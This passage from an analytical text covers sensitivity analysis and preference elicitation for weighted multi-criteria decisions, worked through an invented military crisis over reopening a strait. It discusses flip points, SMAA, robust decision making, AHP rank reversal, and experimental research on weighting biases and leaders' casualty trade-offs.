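Each option's total is a straight line in w, the weight on deaths, and the option with the highest total changes where the top two lines cross. Setting the convoys' total, 0.81 − 0.41w, equal to the blockade's, 0.575 + 0.025w, gives w = 0.235 ÷ 0.435, or 0.540. The blockade's line meets the air strikes' line at 0.570. The convoys therefore have the highest total when w is below 0.540, the blockade from there to 0.570, and the air strikes above that. The stated weight of 0.5 is only 0.04 below the point where the recommendation changes from the convoys to the blockade.

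Few leaders could say whether 0.04 is a lot, so the analyst should translate it into trade-offs. At the flip point, one percentage point of escalation risk is worth about 12.8 deaths and one ally about 34. The convoys still rank first as long as the leader values both more highly than that. The calculation lowers both values together, so they form a single threshold.

The leader can also value escalation risk and allies in deaths instead of using weights. If a point of escalation risk is worth *p* deaths and an ally is worth *a* deaths, the convoys' advantage of five points and four allies outweighs their 200 additional deaths when 5*p* + 4*a* is more than 200. If an ally is worth 40 deaths, *p* could fall from 15 to 8 before the blockade became the better option. If a point is worth 15 deaths, *a* could fall only from 40 to about 31.

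A nearby flip point isn't always alarming, because the two plans are equally good by the leader's values at that point, and just past it the convoys are only slightly worse. If an ally is really worth 30 deaths, choosing the convoys is a mistake equivalent to losing five lives. The mistake is larger if the leader's values are far from the stated ones, or if the staff's estimates are wrong.

### Flipping the estimates and the ranges

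In *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Some Deterministic Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods*, Triantaphyllou (1997) tests the options' performance figures as well as the weights. In the strait, small changes to the performance figures can flip the recommendation just as easily. Under the stated weights, one percentage point of escalation risk counts the same as 15 deaths, and the convoys lead by the equivalent of 35 deaths. That lead disappears if their escalation risk is about 2.3 points higher than the staff estimates. The blockade comes first if the convoys' risk is 12.4 percent instead of 10, if they lose a single ally, or if they result in 636 deaths instead of 600.

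Small errors in several estimates can together flip a recommendation. If the convoys led to 625 deaths and carried an 11 percent chance of escalation, the blockade would be recommended instead, although neither change alone would be enough. An analyst who tests the estimates one at a time would miss this.

Changing the range can also flip the result, as it did in the island case. The scale for deaths runs from 1,000 to zero, but an analyst might reasonably stop it at 700, the highest figure in the table. The air strikes then score 0.512, the blockade 0.502 and the convoys 0.476, so the convoys drop from first to third. Although the weights are the same, the new scale cuts the value of an ally from 40 deaths to 28 and the value of a point from 15 to 10.5.

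The weights should have changed with the scale. A leader who gave 100 points to saving 1,000 lives should give 70 to saving 700. The weights then become about 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24, and the convoys rank first again. In experiments, many people fail to make this adjustment. An analyst who changes a range therefore has to ask for the weights again, or at least show the leader the new exchange rates.

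### Testing every weight

Any of the three weights could be wrong, so the table below gives the flip point for each one when the other two keep their original ratio.

| Weight varied | Stated value | Flip point | New leading plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.5 | 0.540 | Distant blockade |
| Escalation | 0.3 | 0.222 | Air strikes |
| Allies | 0.2 | 0.163 | Distant blockade |

Analysts used to find such limits by trial and error. *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model* (O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating them exactly. The method uses the options' scores and the current weights to find a *weight stability interval* for each weight, the range within which the whole ranking stays the same. Keeping the whole ranking fixed can be a stricter test than a leader needs. For example, if the weight on deaths falls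 below 0.444, the strikes with escorts overtake the air strikes for third place, which hardly matters to someone choosing one plan.

Advisers may want to tell a leader which criterion matters most. BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP*, an online guide, defines the most critical criterion as the one whose weight needs the smallest change to swap two options. In the strait case this is allied support, whose weight has to fall by 0.037. But as a percentage of the stated weight, deaths needs the smallest change, at 8 percent compared with 18 percent for allied support. An adviser could therefore truthfully name either criterion as the most important, depending on whether they measure the change in absolute or percentage terms.

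A fuller test varies all the weights together. With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and the points where plans tie divide it into regions, one for each plan that can win. The convoys win in the region that contains the stated weights, so the analyst looks for the smallest change in the weights that reaches the edge of that region. The smallest change here moves about 0.03 of weight from allies to deaths, at which point the blockade ties with the convoys.

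Mareschal and Wolters (1995) give a method for finding the smallest change in the weights that would put a chosen option first. For the air strikes, that change is a shift of about 0.057 from escalation to deaths. A leader who prefers the air strikes would then have to treat a point of escalation risk as no worse than about 11 deaths. No weights put the strikes with escorts first on these scales.

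### Sampling all the weights

*Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA) calculates which values would make each option the best choice, without needing any stated weights. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) proposed it for groups of decision makers who need not reveal their preferences.

The analyst supplies the table of outcomes, the value functions and any limits on the weights, and can enter uncertain estimates as probability distributions. The computer draws a set of weights at random, scores the plans, records their order and repeats this thousands of times. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) describes the main outputs. The *rank acceptability index* is the share of draws in which a plan takes a given place. A plan's *central weights* are the average of the weights that put it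 first. The *confidence factor* is the chance that the plan comes first under its central weights, given the uncertainty in the estimates.

If every possible set of weights is equally likely, the strait case gives these results:

| Plan | Share of draws in first place | Central weights (deaths, escalation, allies) |
|---|---|---|
| Escorted convoys | 77% | 0.23, 0.38, 0.39 |
| Air strikes | 18% | 0.72, 0.13, 0.16 |
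| Distant blockade | 5% | 0.53, 0.40, 0.07 |
| Strikes with escorts | 0% | none |
| Ground raid | 0% | none |

Calling the convoys robust because of the 77 percent could mislead a leader, since much of that figure comes from weights that most leaders would probably find absurd. The convoys' central weights, for example, imply that one ally is worth about 170 deaths. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which uses SMAA to rank countries, notes that analysts can draw the weights evenly when they have no information about preferences. Drawing them evenly is still an assumption, because the method's results always depend on some probability distribution over the weights, as *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) makes explicit.

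The same table makes the blockade look irrelevant, although it needs the smallest change in the stated weights to become the recommended plan. Paradowski (2026), in *From Exhaustive Robustness to Local Sensitivity*, warns that summaries of the whole range of weights can hide instability near the weights that matter. He proposes changing each weight slightly around a reference point and measuring how strongly each option responds.

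It also helps to ask the leader for rough limits, which are much easier to give than exact weights. Suppose the leader says that a point of escalation risk is worth between 10 and 20 deaths and an ally between 20 and 60. If the computer draws weights evenly within those limits, the convoys win 72 percent of the time, the blockade 22 percent and the air strikes 6 percent. These two ranges are enough to show that the blockade is now clearly the main rival.

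### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

SMAA can vary the estimates, but someone must specify how likely each value is. Experts may not agree on those likelihoods for a question like how a foreign government will respond to a blockade. *Robust decision making*, a method from the research organization RAND, starts from a proposed plan and looks for the circumstances in which it would fail. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this running the analysis backward.

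The inputs are one or more plans, a goal that defines success, a list of uncertain factors with a plausible range for each, and a computer model that calculates outcomes from assumptions. Analysts run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations of assumptions. They then use statistical methods to find a short description of the runs in which the plan missed its goal. Decision makers can use that description to repair the plan or choose another, and the analysts test the revised or new plan the same way.

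One of RAND's examples is the long-range plan of a water agency in Southern California. The analysts varied six factors across 200 cases. They counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate, which happened in 120 cases. High costs came from a combination of three conditions: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, at least a 3 percent drop in the share of it that reached the aquifers, and climate change affecting imported water more than expected. The plan generally did fairly well unless all three occurred.

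The agency could then reduce the failures to about 30 by reviewing the plan every five years and correcting it when supply fell behind demand. The version it adopted, which also expanded recycling and water storage early on, failed in 25 cases.

In an invented example for the strait, a search like this might find that the convoys would lead to more than 800 deaths only if the enemy has far more mines than intelligence analysts believe and a neighboring state also closes its ports. A leader could then ask about the mines, call the neighbor, or prepare to switch to the blockade if the ports close. A leader who knew only that the flip point was 0.540 would not know to take these steps.

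The share of runs in which a plan fails depends on the ranges that the analysts chose, so 120 failures in 200 runs doesn't mean a 60 percent chance of failure. "Robust" also has more than one meaning. Suppose one plan leads to 400 deaths whatever the enemy does, while another leads to 100 if the enemy holds back and 450 if it doesn't. The first plan has the better worst case, but the second has the smaller maximum regret, because choosing it leads to at most 50 more deaths than the alternative, while choosing the first can lead to 300 more. The leader should decide which standard to use.

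Defense planners have used the method for slow decisions. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied it to the mix of munitions the US military should buy. Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019), in *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, highlighted it as suitable for planning future Air Force capabilities. Such choices leave time to build a model and argue about its ranges, but in a crisis a staff would probably need to have the model already.

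### When adding an option reorders the others

A recommendation can also flip without a change in any weight or estimate. In *rank reversal*, adding or removing one option changes the order of the others.

Some software sets each scale from the options currently in the table, giving 1 to the best outcome present and 0 to the worst. With all five plans for the strait, the scale for deaths runs from 700 to 200. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 put the convoys first, with 0.60 to the blockade's 0.58. If the dominated ground raid is deleted, the scale for deaths runs only from 600 to 200, and the scale for escalation shrinks too. With the same weights, the blockade now comes first, with 0.515 to the convoys' 0.50.

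The reason is the same as when the analyst changed the range by hand. Removing the raid from the table lowers the value that the weights give an ally from 40 deaths to 32, so the convoys' four additional allies no longer justify the additional deaths. A staff officer who removed the raid just to tidy up the table before the briefing would have changed the recommendation.

*PEJWAK* (2026), a paper on a new scoring method, gives a simple solution. If analysts set the ends of the scales beforehand, independently of the options, adding or removing an option can't reorder the rest. Moving the ends doesn't always change the order, though. In the paper's data, every deletion moved the end of at least one scale, but five deletions left the remaining options in the same order.

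Rank reversal is best known from the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), one of the most widely used scoring methods. People compare the options two at a time on each criterion and say how many times better one is than the other. AHP converts these ratios into priorities. The common "distributive" version scales the priorities on each criterion to add up to 1 across the options, multiplies them by the criterion weights, and adds up the results for each option.

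Suppose a staff uses AHP to compare only the air strikes and the convoys, with equal weights on saving lives and on political effects. The strikes are three times as good for lives, so they get 0.75 and the convoys 0.25. The convoys are four times as good politically, so they get 0.80 and the strikes 0.20. The convoys win, 0.525 to 0.475. Now someone adds a second convoy plan, identical except that it sails a day later. The scores for each criterion must still add up to 1, so the strikes get 0.60 for lives and 0.11 for politics, while each convoy plan gets 0.20 and 0.44. The strikes now win with 0.36, against 0.32 for each convoy plan. A staff that preferred the strikes could produce this result by presenting the convoys as two options.

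Summing across several criteria is an important part of the problem. According to *A modified axiomatic foundation of the analytic hierarchy process* (2020), adding or deleting an option doesn't change the order of the others if there is only one criterion and the judgments are consistent.

*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) reviews the long dispute over whether rank reversal is a flaw. Thomas Saaty, who created AHP, argued with Luis Vargas that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. James Dyer replied that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on an irrelevant third. Saaty has a point when the new option carries information. A plan that reopens the strait with 50 deaths might well change how a leader feels about one with 600. In that case, the leader should revise the exchange rates openly. In the convoy example,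 the program revised them, even though the later sailing date gave no new information.

Saaty and Vargas also proposed an "ideal" version of AHP, which divides the options' priorities on each criterion by the best option's priority instead of by the total. With this version, the convoys in the example above win with or without the duplicate. The ranking can still reverse if the new option is the best on some criterion, because the divisor changes. Mazurek and Calvo also list reports of rank reversal in ordinary weighted scoring, in TOPSIS, which ranks options by their distance from an ideal one, and in two other popular families of methods, PROMETHEE and ELECTRE.

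Mazurek and Calvo add a new form of the problem, from a NASA exercise for a planned space station in lunar orbit. Astronauts had compared 20 features of the living quarters in pairs, marking only which was more important or that they were equal. Under NASA's manual, "more important" counted as twice as important. Mazurek and Calvo took the first six features and tried other multiples. At two or three times, trash removal ranked above a room table. At four times or more, the table ranked higher, although the astronauts' answers were the same. Calculating the priorities with geometric means avoids this reversal.

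Some proposals for military AI use AHP. In *Fuzzy AHP Model for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Ambtman rank plans with a version that replaces exact ratios with overlapping ranges. Maathuis describes fuzzy AHP as effective against rank reversal. But Mazurek and Calvo cite work that found reversals could still occur in a related version, where people give intervals instead of exact ratios. The staff can easily check for reversals by deleting each losing option in turn, duplicating the winner, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

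### The adviser chooses what to vary

All these tests start from an existing table or model. A flip point can't show that an objective is missing, and an adviser who wants the convoys can vary only the weights that wouldn't change that recommendation. The leader may then feel more confident than before despite having less reason to be.

Wall and MacKenzie's radar exercise is an innocent example. They varied the weights on availability, performance and ease of operation, and found that a radar called SkyRay was a fairly robust first choice. Within performance, though, they kept the weight on resistance to jamming at zero. In a later scenario the enemy acquires jammers, and a different radar, Sweeper, ranks first. On their original figures, Sweeper would overtake SkyRay once resistance to jamming received about a tenth of the total weight. Wall and MacKenzie present this scenario themselves,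 but someone selling SkyRay could have stopped after the first test.

Leaving out even a minor objective can change a ranking. Więckowski, Kołodziejczyk and Sałabun (2025), in *Assessing the impact of criteria removal on Multi-Criteria Decision-Making stability*, generated hundreds of thousands of random problems with ten options each and removed the least important criterion from each problem. With four criteria, this changed the ranking in 76 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the scoring method. With twelve, the ranking changed in 32 to 37 percent. These figures overstate the danger to a leader, because most of the changes were small and a swap between eighth and ninth place counted as much as a new winner. They still suggest that a leader has reason to be wary of a table with few objectives.

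A single robustness score makes the adviser's choices harder to see. Maathuis's AI system compares three plans for a cyber operation. The preferred plan gets 41.8 percent of the total score, and the second gets 35.3 percent. Maathuis takes the system's robustness score of 0.06 as a sign that the ranking is stable under slight changes in the experts' judgments. A commander can't tell from this score which judgment would have to change, or by how much, for the second plan to rank first.

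One reply is to have someone else rerun the analysis. In 2007, the US Congress debated whether to renew a program that backed private insurance against terrorism, which it eventually did. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the program would cost taxpayers money, but both had assumed that, without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Analysts at RAND varied that assumption from no compensation to full compensation, along with 16 other factors, and reached the opposite conclusion. By their account, the two agencies would have reached a different answer if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation.

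This was a success for sensitivity analysis, but it depended on outsiders who had their own model, access to the data and permission to question the assumption. A president considering a secret operation may have no such group. A second team would probably use the same intelligence as the first, so if the first team's estimate of escalation came from a bad source, the second team would repeat the error.

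Another reply is to remove the adviser's discretion with a rule that the staff, or the AI system, must calculate the flip point for every weight and every estimate and report the nearest ones in plain units. For the strait, the report might read: "The convoys stay first unless an ally is worth less than 31 deaths, their risk of escalation is above 12.3 percent, or they lose one ally." Such a sentence takes seconds to read and would make the blockade hard to hide.

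But "nearest" has to be defined on a common scale, since nobody can compare 2.3 percentage points with one ally directly. The natural choice is to measure each change against the uncertainty in its figure, which the staff usually supplies too. If the staff claims to know the risk of escalation to within two points, the flip at 12.3 percent falls just outside the range and may drop out of the report, but it belongs in the first line if they admit to an error of five points. Changes in combination are also hard to report, because the strait table's 15 estimates and three weights make 153 pairs to test, too many for a leader to read. And the rule covers only what is in the table, so it wouldn't reveal the missing column for whether the strait would reopen.

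## Experiments on asking people for their trade-offs

A leader may not have ratings like the 100, 60 and 40 in the strait example in mind, or may not give the same ones next week. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, an early survey of the field, Keeney (1975) called measuring preferences the weakest link in decision analysis. Psychologists have tested such measurements many times since. Most of their subjects were students or members of the public, who answered questions about things like apartments and medical programs. Only a few studies included officers or officials.

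### Four ways to ask

The ratings for the strait came from *swing weighting*. An analyst might begin by saying, "The strait reopens with 1,000 deaths, a 40 percent chance of a wider war and no allies. You can fix one of these completely. Which one?" If the leader picks deaths, the analyst rates that fix 100 and asks the leader to rate eliminating the chance of war on the same scale. The answer for the strait was 60, which made eliminating the 40 percent chance of war worth as much as saving 600 lives.

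*Trade-off matching* finds the exchange rate without using points. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes the standard version. The analyst sets the ranges, asks which objective matters most, and then compares that objective with each of the others while holding the rest at their worst levels. For the strait, the analyst might ask, "One plan leads to 1,000 deaths and no chance of a wider war. Another has a 40 percent chance of war. How few deaths would the second plan need for you to find them equally good?" The same leader should answer 400, because 600 fewer deaths make up for a 40-percentage-point increase in the risk of war.

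Many people find it easier to choose between two plans. An interviewer might ask, "Would you take 300 deaths and a 20 percent chance of war, or 500 deaths and a 10 percent chance?" Someone who would accept at most 15 more deaths to lower the chance of war by one percentage point would take the first plan, since the second adds 20 deaths per point. If the second plan had only 400 deaths, the same person would switch to it. Those two answers show that the person's exchange rate is between 10 and 20 deaths per point, and further questions would narrow the range.

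*Lotteries* reveal a leader's attitude to risk. An analyst might ask whether the leader would prefer a plan that is certain to cause 600 deaths or one with an even chance of causing none or 1,000. The gamble has 500 expected deaths, so a leader who chooses the certain 600 accepts 100 more expected deaths to avoid the worst case. Lotteries can also supply weights. The leader compares a plan that is best on deaths and worst on every other objective with a gamble that has a chance *p* of being best on every objective and is otherwise worst on all of them. The *p* at which the leader finds the two equally good is the weight for deaths. If the weights for all the objectives sum to 1, the analyst can add up the weighted scores. If they don't, Keeney gives a multiplicative formula.

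Keeney also describes a test of such questions on people who made the relevant judgments in their work. Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe a landing would be with different cloud heights, visibility and remaining fuel, and built a utility function for each pilot from the answers. They then had each pilot choose one situation from each of forty pairs, compared the choices with the function's predictions, and judged the results satisfactory. However, pilots have landed in bad weather many times and seen how it went, while no president has that kind of experience with a percentage point of escalation risk.

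### Ranges and sub-objectives

When the analyst shortened the scale for deaths in the strait from 1,000 to 700, the leader's rating for deaths should have fallen from 100 to 70. Researchers measure this correction with a *range sensitivity index*, which is 1 for a full correction and 0 for none. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects results from eight studies. The index averaged 0.34 in the experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993). In work funded by the Pentagon's research agency, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weigh the features of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and found almost no correction.

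The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three procedures. The range sensitivity index was 0.12 when he asked people directly how important each attribute was, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-off matching. He argues that people take ranges into account to the extent that the task makes them compare one improvement with another.

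In the strait case, that difference could decide the recommendation. On the shorter scale, the convoys stay first only if the leader lowers the rating for deaths to about 82, which is roughly three-fifths of the full correction. If the leader makes only a third of the correction and stops at 90, the blockade ranks first, and with no correction the air strikes do. Most staff officers would probably think first of asking "How important are deaths to you?", which is the worst question to ask.

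Monat draws a different lesson from the same evidence. In his example, a buyer gives price 70 percent of the weight and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the price scale runs only from $15,900 to $16,100, the cheapest car wins easily, although it saves at most $200 and is no better in any other respect. Monat thinks people have a general sense of what matters to them and won't adjust it properly for each new table. He would therefore set the ends of each scale at the best and worst values the person can imagine, and let people give ordinary importance weights. This works well for car prices, but it's much harder to say where the scale should end for deaths in a war, and a leader who imagines 60,000 deaths needs very different weights from one who imagines 1,000. Monat also acknowledges that the same option often wins even when people adjust their weights poorly.

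The number of columns also matters, because experiments suggest that people give an objective more total weight when an analyst splits it into more detailed parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) studied this effect in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), who worked with employees of an electric utility, suggest in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* that people start by dividing the weight equally among whatever they see and then adjust toward what they really think, but not far enough.

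If that is right, splitting an objective into more columns can change the recommendation in the strait example. When deaths are one column of three, they start with a third of the weight. If the staff lists soldiers, foreign civilians and enemy conscripts separately, deaths fill three columns of five and start with three-fifths. Suppose the leader's considered weights would be 0.5 for deaths and 0.3 and 0.2 for the other two objectives, but the leader moves only a third of the way from the starting weights toward them. Deaths end up with 0.39 in the first case, which keeps the convoys first, and 0.57 in the second, which puts the air strikes first (assuming that the three kinds of death rise and fall together). Showing the leader who would die is still a good idea, but the analyst should first get a weight for deaths as a whole and then divide it among the three groups.

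*Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that averages over large groups don't describe individuals, and that averaging itself pushes weights toward equality. The experiments therefore can't predict how far off a particular president would be.

### Where the questions start

Trade-off matching did best on ranges, but Sun and colleagues found another weakness in it. They asked 336 people in six European countries to weigh an apartment's rent, its distance from work and its distance from a shopping center. Each person said how much improvement in their most important attribute would match a full improvement in each of the others. They also said how much improvement in each attribute would match a full improvement in the least important one.

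A person with settled preferences would give the same weights both ways. On average, participants gave the most important attribute a weight of 0.59 in the first direction and 0.55 in the second, and the middle one 0.27 and 0.33. Sun and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which people begin at the worst level of whichever attribute they are adjusting, move upward, and stop too soon. In the strait, a change of 0.04 in the weight on deaths, as large as the average shift for the most important attribute, is enough to replace the convoys with the blockade. Some individuals' weights shifted much more, by up to 0.66 for the middle attribute.

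The questions are also hard, even when they are about renting an apartment. Sun and colleagues had dropped another 68 people who gave values outside the stated ranges or repeatedly gave the same value, which suggests confusion or boredom.

Starting points also affect people who search for a plan without stating any weights. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment by Buchanan and Corner on production schedules. One program started from a given schedule and let people improve it step by step, while another let them explore the possibilities freely. The starting schedule influenced the final choice only with the first program. A staff that opens a discussion with its favorite plan and invites the president to adjust it may influence the final choice in the same way.

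### Whether there is anything to find

Many psychologists think people often have no exchange rate until someone asks for one, and then construct it on the spot, partly from the question itself. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein did much to develop this view. In a report on his research, Tversky cites a large body of evidence that procedures which ought to be equivalent give systematically different answers. On this view, the differences are more than measurement error, because a leader may have no true weights for clumsy questions to distort.

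Slovic's 1975 baseball experiment shows why he came to doubt that preferences are stable. He described one player with a batting average of .287 and another with an average of .273 and 26 home runs. He asked people how many home runs the first player would need to be as valuable as the second. Later, he asked the same people to choose between the two players they had made equal. If they were indifferent, their choices should have split about evenly. Instead, they mostly chose the player with the better batting average.

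Analysts who promise to discover a leader's values have a problem if their questions help to create the leader's answers, because they then have some of the influence that these methods were supposed to return to the leader.

But people often form a judgment only when they need one. A judge doesn't choose a sentence for every possible case in advance, and courts have procedures to help produce a defensible one, though Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which a roll of the dice influenced the sentences that legal professionals proposed. A constructed exchange rate is usable if the leader still accepts it after hearing what it implies and after answering the question in another form. The staff officer who would otherwise supply the weights would also be constructing them. Slovic himself favors asking. In *Informing Decisions to Prevent Genocide* (2012), Västfjäll, Slovic and Gregory argue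 that governments need tools such as decision analysis because unaided judgment neglects mass suffering.

### Why choices favor security

The baseball fans in Slovic's study tended to favor the statistic that was easier to defend. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic developed this finding into the *prominence effect* in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). People give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they match them, which means adjusting one option until it is as attractive as the other.

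Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, looked for the effect in decisions about saving lives. In two large studies, people compared pairs of medical projects. They first filled in a missing number to make the projects equally attractive, such as how many men one project would have to save to match one that saved 100 women. Between 88 and 95 percent treated men and women as equally valuable. When the same people then had to choose between the projects, over 80 percent chose to save the women. They also tended to favor children over adults and their own group over outsiders, even when the project they chose saved fewer people.

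Slovic thinks governments do something similar with national security. In *Vladimir Putin and the Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a 2023 talk, Slovic and McDermott describe "security prominence", in which leaders' sincerely expressed humanitarian values shrink or collapse when they conflict with security. They quote President Obama in 2013, when about 80,000 people had died in Syria. He called the humanitarian interests legitimate but said his "bottom line" had to be America's security.

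McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, applies this to nuclear decisions. She attributes the effect to people's need to justify their actions to themselves and others. Protecting one's own citizens is the easiest justification, so it can excuse almost any amount of harm to foreigners. She expects the effect to be especially dangerous when new weapons leave less time to decide, and when a leader faces few institutional checks.

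In the strait case, suppose a leader says that one point of escalation risk is worth 15 deaths. The staff then offers two plans, one of which would cause 150 more deaths among foreign sailors but carry a risk of war ten points lower. The plans are equal by the leader's own figures, but the prominence effect predicts that the leader will choose the one that better protects the country from war, and will do so again with the next such pair.

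How much this matters depends on how large the effect is and which answer reflects people's true preferences, and the experiments settle neither. Erlandsson and colleagues had people choose between projects they had just declared equal, so even a slight preference could decide the choice. Their results show the direction of the effect but not how many lives people would give up to follow that preference. It also isn't obvious that the matched answer is the true one. People may say that a man's life is worth as much as a woman's because that is the respectable answer, then reveal what they really prefer when they choose. Obama may similarly have thought about Syria carefully and decided that a president owes more to Americans. Delaney and Slovic, who write about the lawyers advising presidents on such decisions, present prominence as a hypothesis about why the United States has declined to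 use force in humanitarian crises. An analyst can at least measure the gap for one leader. If the leader keeps picking the safer plan, the analyst raises the number of deaths in that plan until the leader switches, then shows the leader both exchange rates, one from matching and one from choosing, and asks which to use.

Slovic and McDermott describe another difficulty in weighing lives, *psychic numbing*, in which each further death affects people less as the total grows. A leader might give up a lot to reduce deaths from 100 to zero and very little to reduce them from 10,100 to 10,000. The analyst should ask whether this is the leader's considered view before building it into the value function. Separately, in survey experiments, the set of nuclear options shown also changes people's choices.

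### Prices that nobody wants to state

Some people refuse to answer at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term *taboo trade-off* for an exchange between something sacred, such as a life, and something ordinary, such as money. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the child. When he had to choose between two children, which Tetlock calls a *tragic trade-off*, they thought better of him if he took a long time.

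So the outrage depends partly on what the deaths are traded against. Weighing deaths against the chance of a wider war is a tragic trade-off, because a wider war also kills people. Accepting forty deaths for the sake of one ally sounds much worse. The analyst can often ask what the ally would contribute. If its airfields would shorten the operation and save lives, the analyst should include those lives in the estimate of deaths, which leaves the leader fewer benefits to weigh separately. Weighing deaths against the remaining benefits, such as the value of the alliance in the next decade, will still be uncomfortable.

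Leaders also have political reasons to be vague. An opponent could put "the president thinks an ally is worth 40 dead sailors" in an advertisement. An enemy who learned the figure would know roughly how many people to kill to make the operation seem not worth it. Vagueness also helps coalitions, since ministers who would never agree on the value of a life may still agree on a blockade. And a leader who expects the answer to leak may give a number that sounds acceptable instead of an honest one, which would make the calculation misleading.

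However, a leader who declines to name an exchange rate will still act on one, and unstated values are the most likely to lose out to security. The arguments for vagueness are strong against publishing the number but much weaker against asking for it in private, as negotiators have sometimes done before real talks. The leader may not even need to give a number. With escalation risk valued at 15 deaths a point, the choice between the convoys and the blockade depends only on whether the leader values an ally at more or less than about 31 deaths. "Clearly more" is a sufficient answer and would be unlikely to attract much press attention.

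### What American elites said about acceptable deaths

In the late 1990s, the political scientists Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi asked military officers, influential civilians and the general public in the United States for the highest number of American military deaths that would be acceptable to achieve each of three missions. CASI, a British group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq, circulated the results on its mailing list.

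| Mission | Military elite | Civilian elite | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilize a democratic government in Congo | 284 | 484 | 6,861 |
| Prevent Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction | 6,016 | 19,045 | 29,853 |
| Defend Taiwan against invasion by China | 17,425 | 17,554 | 20,172 |

This is close to a matching question that sets deaths against a successful mission. All three groups would accept far fewer deaths for Congo than for the other two missions, so the answers weren't random. But the officers would accept the most deaths for Taiwan, while the civilian elite and the public would accept the most for Iraq. The public's figure for Congo was 24 times the officers', whereas the groups hardly differed on Taiwan. The officers would accept about 61 times as many deaths for Taiwan as for Congo, while the public would accept only three times as many.

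The figures have limits. A few very large answers can pull up an average. The question covers only American troops and assumes success, so the answers don't show what trade-offs people would accept involving foreign civilians or a plan that might fail. The question is also 25 years old and predates the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Feaver and Gelpi also found that military and civilian leaders overwhelmingly agreed that the American public will rarely tolerate large numbers of casualties, according to The China Desk (1999), a blog that quotes their article. The public's own answers suggest otherwise. A review from the Independent Institute calls their later book, *Choosing Your Battles*, important but not completely persuasive. A leader who gives a high weight to deaths may therefore be expressing a moral view or a mistaken forecast about voters. The analyst has to ask which, because a poll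 could correct the forecast.

Studies of elites are scarce. Busby, Kafura and colleagues (2020), in *Multilateralism and the Use of Force*, note that research on how international approval affects support for military action has paid little attention to the people who make or shape foreign policy. On present evidence, the public's weights are a poor substitute for a leader's, as the figures for Congo show. The biases found in experiments probably generalize to leaders better than the weights do. Studies have found anchoring among physicians, economic forecasters and legal professionals, although legal expertise can affect its strength. The prominence effect could even be stronger in leaders than in students, since leaders must justify their choices to far more people.

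### Checking the answers

An analyst can catch many of these problems by asking for the same trade-off in more than one way, since two exchange rates imply a third. The leader in the strait values the full reduction in escalation risk at 600 lives, or 15 deaths per point, and the support of all ten allies at 400 lives. The ten allies should therefore be worth about 27 points of risk. The analyst then asks directly, "How much extra risk of war would you accept to have all ten allies with you?" If the leader says 15 points, that answer values each ally at about 22 deaths, while the earlier answers implied 40.

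The flip point of 31 lies between those figures, so one answer leads to the convoys and the other to the blockade. Averaging the figures would produce a meaningless tie at 31. It would be better to show the leader the contradiction, ask what allied support is expected to achieve, and see whether either figure changes. If neither does, the analyst should report a range of 22 to 40 deaths per ally and say that the leader's values don't yet settle the choice.

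Sun and colleagues tested a formal version of this check, the *best-worst tradeoff*, which finds the weights that best fit the answers from both directions. It gave the middle attribute a weight of 0.30, between the 0.27 and 0.33 from the separate directions. A method that fits both sets of answers was almost bound to land between them, and nobody knows the true weights, so the experiment can't show that the combined weights are more accurate. Sun and colleagues conclude that the method reduces anchoring, and they have a good reason to expect some benefit, because the errors in the two sets of answers should push the weights in opposite directions. In their review of earlier research, changing the structure of a task reduced anchoring more reliably than warning people about it or urging them to think harder.

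The other remedies have similar support. Trade-off and swing questions make people more sensitive to ranges, and Jacobi and Hobbs offer a model for correcting weights after an objective has been split. These remedies make answers more coherent, but it is much harder to test whether leaders who give more coherent answers make better decisions about war.

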